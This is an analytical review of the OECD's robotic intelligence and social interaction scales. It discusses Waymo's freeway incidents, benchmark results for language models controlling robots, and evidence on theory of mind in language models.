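Cherie Ho, Rebecca Martin, Jonathan Francis and Jean Oh built the robotic intelligence scale on six dimensions. Four describe the task: how complex it is, how abstractly it is defined, how much social interaction it involves, and what ethical issues limit the way a robot may do it. The other two describe the setting: the complexity of the environment and the amount of uncertainty. Abstraction matters because it determines how much the robot has to work out for itself. For example, a robot told to get the house ready for guests has to decide what needs doing, whereas an instruction to fetch the red cup from the table already specifies the task.

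| Level | What the robot can do | Example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple, repetitive tasks in a fully known setting, without dealing with people | Basic factory assembly; robot vacuum cleaners |
| 2 | Predefined tasks in semi-structured environments, with minimal human interaction | Carrying medical supplies; picking fruit |
| 3 | Multi-step tasks with loosely defined parts; working with people; coping with changes in light or weather | Both transport and cleaning in a hospital; helping to assemble furniture |
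| 4 | Several long, complex tasks in changing conditions; knowing its own limits | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
| 5 | Many complex tasks in unstructured settings; refining vague instructions; refusing unethical ones | Home help for people with disabilities; high-performance driving in diverse conditions |

The examples don't always fit the descriptions. A robot vacuum cleaner is a typical level 1 system, but level 1 systems need fully known and predictable surroundings, and homes with pets or small children rarely provide them.

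Ho and her co-authors reviewed the literature, held several workshops and interviewed researchers to reach a consensus. Robotics also has competitions in areas such as complex manufacturing, space exploration and services for people. A competition is closer to a test than an interview is, because several robots attempt the same task under the same rules. But each competition covers one area of application, whereas the scale is meant to cover all of them.

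According to the OECD, the most advanced systems in November 2024 were autonomous delivery robots and industrial automation. They did predefined tasks well in structured surroundings and could navigate places mapped beforehand, but had trouble dealing with people and unforeseen events. The experts rated them at level 2 because robots couldn't reliably carry out multi-step tasks or collaborate with people.

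The judgement about collaboration has some independent support from PARTNR, a benchmark in which AI agents share household tasks with a partner in simulation. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the PARTNR developers' finding that leading models coordinated poorly, lost track of tasks and failed to recover from errors. When the developers paired models with real people, each pair needed about 10% more steps than a person working alone.

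### Driverless cars as a test case

High-performance driving in diverse and dynamic environments is a typical level 5 task on the robotic intelligence scale. Yet Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in 2024. The OECD doesn't mention driverless cars when it explains its robotic intelligence rating, even though its main example for the vision rating is a high-end autonomous vehicle.

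Waymo's safety record is strong. In the company's published comparisons, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Even so, on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned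 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The crash record is compatible with the ban, because a car can drive into a closed lane among road workers without hitting anyone, and crash statistics would not include that. Waymo stressed that the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. The record is also weaker evidence about freeways than about city streets, because Waymo offered freeway rides in only some of the 15 areas where it operates.

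The failures fit the OECD's description of where robots have trouble. In a construction closure or a police traffic break, people temporarily change the normal rules, and a driver has to work out what those people want. Most human drivers recognise a line of patrol cars slowing the traffic, even if they have never seen one before.

Even a flawless driverless taxi would not reach level 4 or 5, because both levels involve several kinds of task and the taxi does only one. It can't carry luggage upstairs, for example. Its instructions are also very clear, since the passenger picks a destination. But city traffic is far more complex and uncertain than the "mostly static" surroundings of level 2. The taxi is well above level 2 on the two dimensions that describe the setting, and perhaps no higher than level 2 on abstraction.

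Waymo shows that AI can handle a lot of uncertainty when the task is fixed and developers have had years to prepare. It doesn't show that the same methods would produce a robot that can also cook. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* warns that abilities in narrow applications may be hard to combine into a system that performs well in general. Driving is a poor example of level 5 for the same reason. If doing a typical task were enough to earn a level, a good self-driving taxi could raise the robotic intelligence rating from 2 to 5 even if no robot had done other tasks, such as assembling a chair.

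### Language models in control of robots

General-purpose language models can also control robots. Unlike a driverless taxi, which does one task fairly reliably, they can attempt many tasks but fail at a lot of them.

Some of the evidence comes from demonstrations. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was remarkably good. Under the OECD's rule, a single success like this doesn't count towards a rating, because nobody knows how often it would happen again.

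Repeated trials are more useful. In Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, a model controls a real two-armed robot and attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Other tasks depend more on reasoning than on dexterity, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach or following instructions on a hidden note.

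Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of language models on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

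With 100 episodes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 70%, and the range would be wider if the model tends to succeed or fail in all episodes of a given task. The test's design is more interesting than the exact score because coping with new rooms and lighting is part of level 3, and using feedback to improve is part of level 4. A model that writes itself better instructions after five attempts shows a little of both abilities. But it failed 39 times, and the test took place in a simulator, where contact between objects is simpler than in a real kitchen.

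The results also depend on how developers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly. They can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, a separate program that turns commands such as "walk forward" into movements. Without one, even the leading models could not control a humanoid. The OECD rates the whole system, so this does not affect its rating, but any success is partly due to the controller.

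A rating of 2 for robotic intelligence still seems right. Level 3 requires dependable multi-step work alongside people, and a robot that fails four times in ten isn't dependable. But the success rate doubled in two months, so the rating may soon be out of date.

### The social interaction scale

Brian Scassellati, Ana Paiva and twelve colleagues developed the social interaction scale. Three of its seven dimensions describe the social context: embodiment (having a physical body with which to sense and act), social memory (the ability to remember people and earlier encounters and use those memories), and identity (having a distinct and consistent character or role). The other four are skills: social communication, affective skills (recognising and responding to emotions), social perception (reading other people and groups), and social problem solving.

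At level 1, a system detects that somebody is there and gives scripted responses. At level 2, it recognises individuals, detects emotion from tone and context, and applies past experience to recurring problems. At level 3, a system interprets body language, infers what people intend and manages simple group dynamics. At level 4, a system can catch a waiter's eye or judge when to interrupt a group. At level 5, a system fits into any social setting.

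The OECD counts social interaction among the domains that lack formal assessments, so it chose AI systems that illustrate current work at different levels and analysed several well-known ones on all seven dimensions. Judging these systems is difficult because, as the OECD points out, people tend to believe that AI systems are socially responsive even when they aren't.

Public opinion is a poor substitute for a test. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 63.5% of respondents chose one of the top two answers out of five when asked whether AI agents have social intelligence. People who gave higher answers also tended to find AI agents natural and human-like, with a correlation of 0.56, but either impression could lead to the other. Barchard, Lapping-Carr and colleagues developed 20 scales for rating how socially intelligent a robot seems, and had people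 apply them to videos of robots. Such ratings are useful to a company designing a robot, but they don't show what the robot understands.

### GPT-4o and AIBO

GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO, the two systems that the OECD uses to explain the rating, have little in common.

| Dimension | GPT-4o | AIBO |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | None | Has a body |
| Identity | None | Basic |
| Social memory | Strong | No judgement given |
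| Social perception | Limited | Basic |
| Social problem solving | Better than AIBO's | Much more basic than GPT-4o's |

GPT-4o and AIBO are both at level 2, but for most purposes the table is more useful than their shared rating. The two systems suit different uses, such as advice on apologising to a colleague for GPT-4o and greeting someone at the door for AIBO.

The judgements behind the table are rough. The difference between "limited" and "basic" perception is unclear. The OECD credits GPT-4o with strong social memory but also lists limited social memory among the remaining challenges for AI. GPT-4o could also process images and speech, although many people used it only for text.

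A system that only exchanges text is at a large disadvantage on this scale. The description of level 2 begins with movements that express emotion, level 3 with body language, and level 4 with gestures. If "most aspects" of a level means at least four of the seven dimensions, GPT-4o would have to meet the standard on four of only five, because it has no body and, according to the OECD, no identity, while AIBO could fall short on three of the seven and still qualify. However well it understood people, a system without a body could not reach level 5, which requires AI to match every aspect of the human ability.

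The order of the example tasks also seems to reflect what is difficult for robots. Describing a scene from someone else's perspective is a level 5 task, and attracting a waiter's attention is level 4. A language model can attempt the first task in writing, but it has no body with which to signal a waiter.

### Whether AI lacks theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. The OECD states without qualification that AI lacks it and therefore can't infer social intentions. Other parts of the same report are hard to reconcile with this claim. On the problem-solving scale, the OECD places theory-of-mind reasoning at level 3 and credits socially interactive agents with basic social reasoning. The language scale includes some social reasoning at level 3, the level the OECD gave language models.

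Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief stories. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Predicting that Anna will look in the drawer requires keeping track of what she believes as well as where the keys are. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave such tests to people and language models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble recognising a faux pas. These results came out months before the OECD finalised its ratings.

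Results on familiar tests don't settle the matter, because a model may have learned the form of the test. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses short everyday stories in which a character doesn't know something important, such as a shopper who picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps. GPT-4o could nearly always tell that the character didn't know, but it correctly predicted what the character would do next in only 49.5% of cases. When the researchers reminded it of its answer about what the character knew, its accuracy rose to 93.5%.

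That is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of theory of mind. GPT-4o could make the inference, but it often failed to use it without a prompt. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes predicting what a partner will do from adapting one's own behaviour to that partner. Leading open models could predict well and still adapt poorly, even to partners who followed very simple strategies.

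Language models also outscore people on tests of emotional understanding. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against 56% for people. Choosing the best response from a list is easier than finding it during an argument, so the result doesn't show that a model would handle an argument better than a person would.

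All of these results come from models much older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and they mostly concern written situations. Perception in a shared physical space requires different tests. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in everyday encounters with people, divides social intelligence into 15 skills and compares how other benchmarks cover them. Only half of the 14 other benchmarks it names test the perception of social signals such as facial expressions. The two named after theory of mind, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, do not, so a high score on either would not show whether a robot can tell from someone's face that it should stop talking.

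The OECD's claim would have been better supported if it had said that AI uses theory of mind unreliably, especially outside text. That correction might not change the rating, because level 3 requires a system to infer intentions and then respond to them in a changing situation, and GPT-4o was weak at that step.

### Whether a body should count

The best argument for including embodiment is that the scale is supposed to describe the whole human ability. People communicate through gaze, posture, distance and timing, and a nurse calming a frightened patient relies on all of them. If the OECD left out embodiment, a chatbot might reach level 5 while unable to do much of what such a job requires. Robots seem far from managing this kind of interaction. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, an outlook on future technology, calls social intelligence in robots "a distant goal".

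The OECD acknowledges that social interaction is possible without a body, and other researchers define the underlying ability without reference to one. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) defines social cognition as understanding and reasoning about other people's emotions, beliefs, desires and social cues. Social cognition combines empathy and theory of mind, and a system could in principle show both over the telephone.

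Including the body in the social rating also counts the same weakness several times, because manipulation and robotic intelligence already depend on having a body, and social interaction is one of the dimensions of robotic intelligence. This matters when the OECD compares AI with the demands of jobs. A call-centre worker needs patience, tact and a good memory of the customer's last complaint, but doesn't need gestures. A low social rating that partly reflects the lack of a body would make AI look further from doing that job than it is.

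The scale can also produce the opposite error. Driverless taxis routinely coordinate turn-taking at intersections, a typical level 3 social task, but that does not mean they are better than GPT-4o at dealing with people.

Separate ratings for the social context and the four skills would avoid most of these problems. The example systems have already been analysed on all seven dimensions, so the OECD could publish these profiles alongside the single number. GPT-4o's profile would then show its conversational ability, and an employer hiring for a hospital ward could still see that it has no body.
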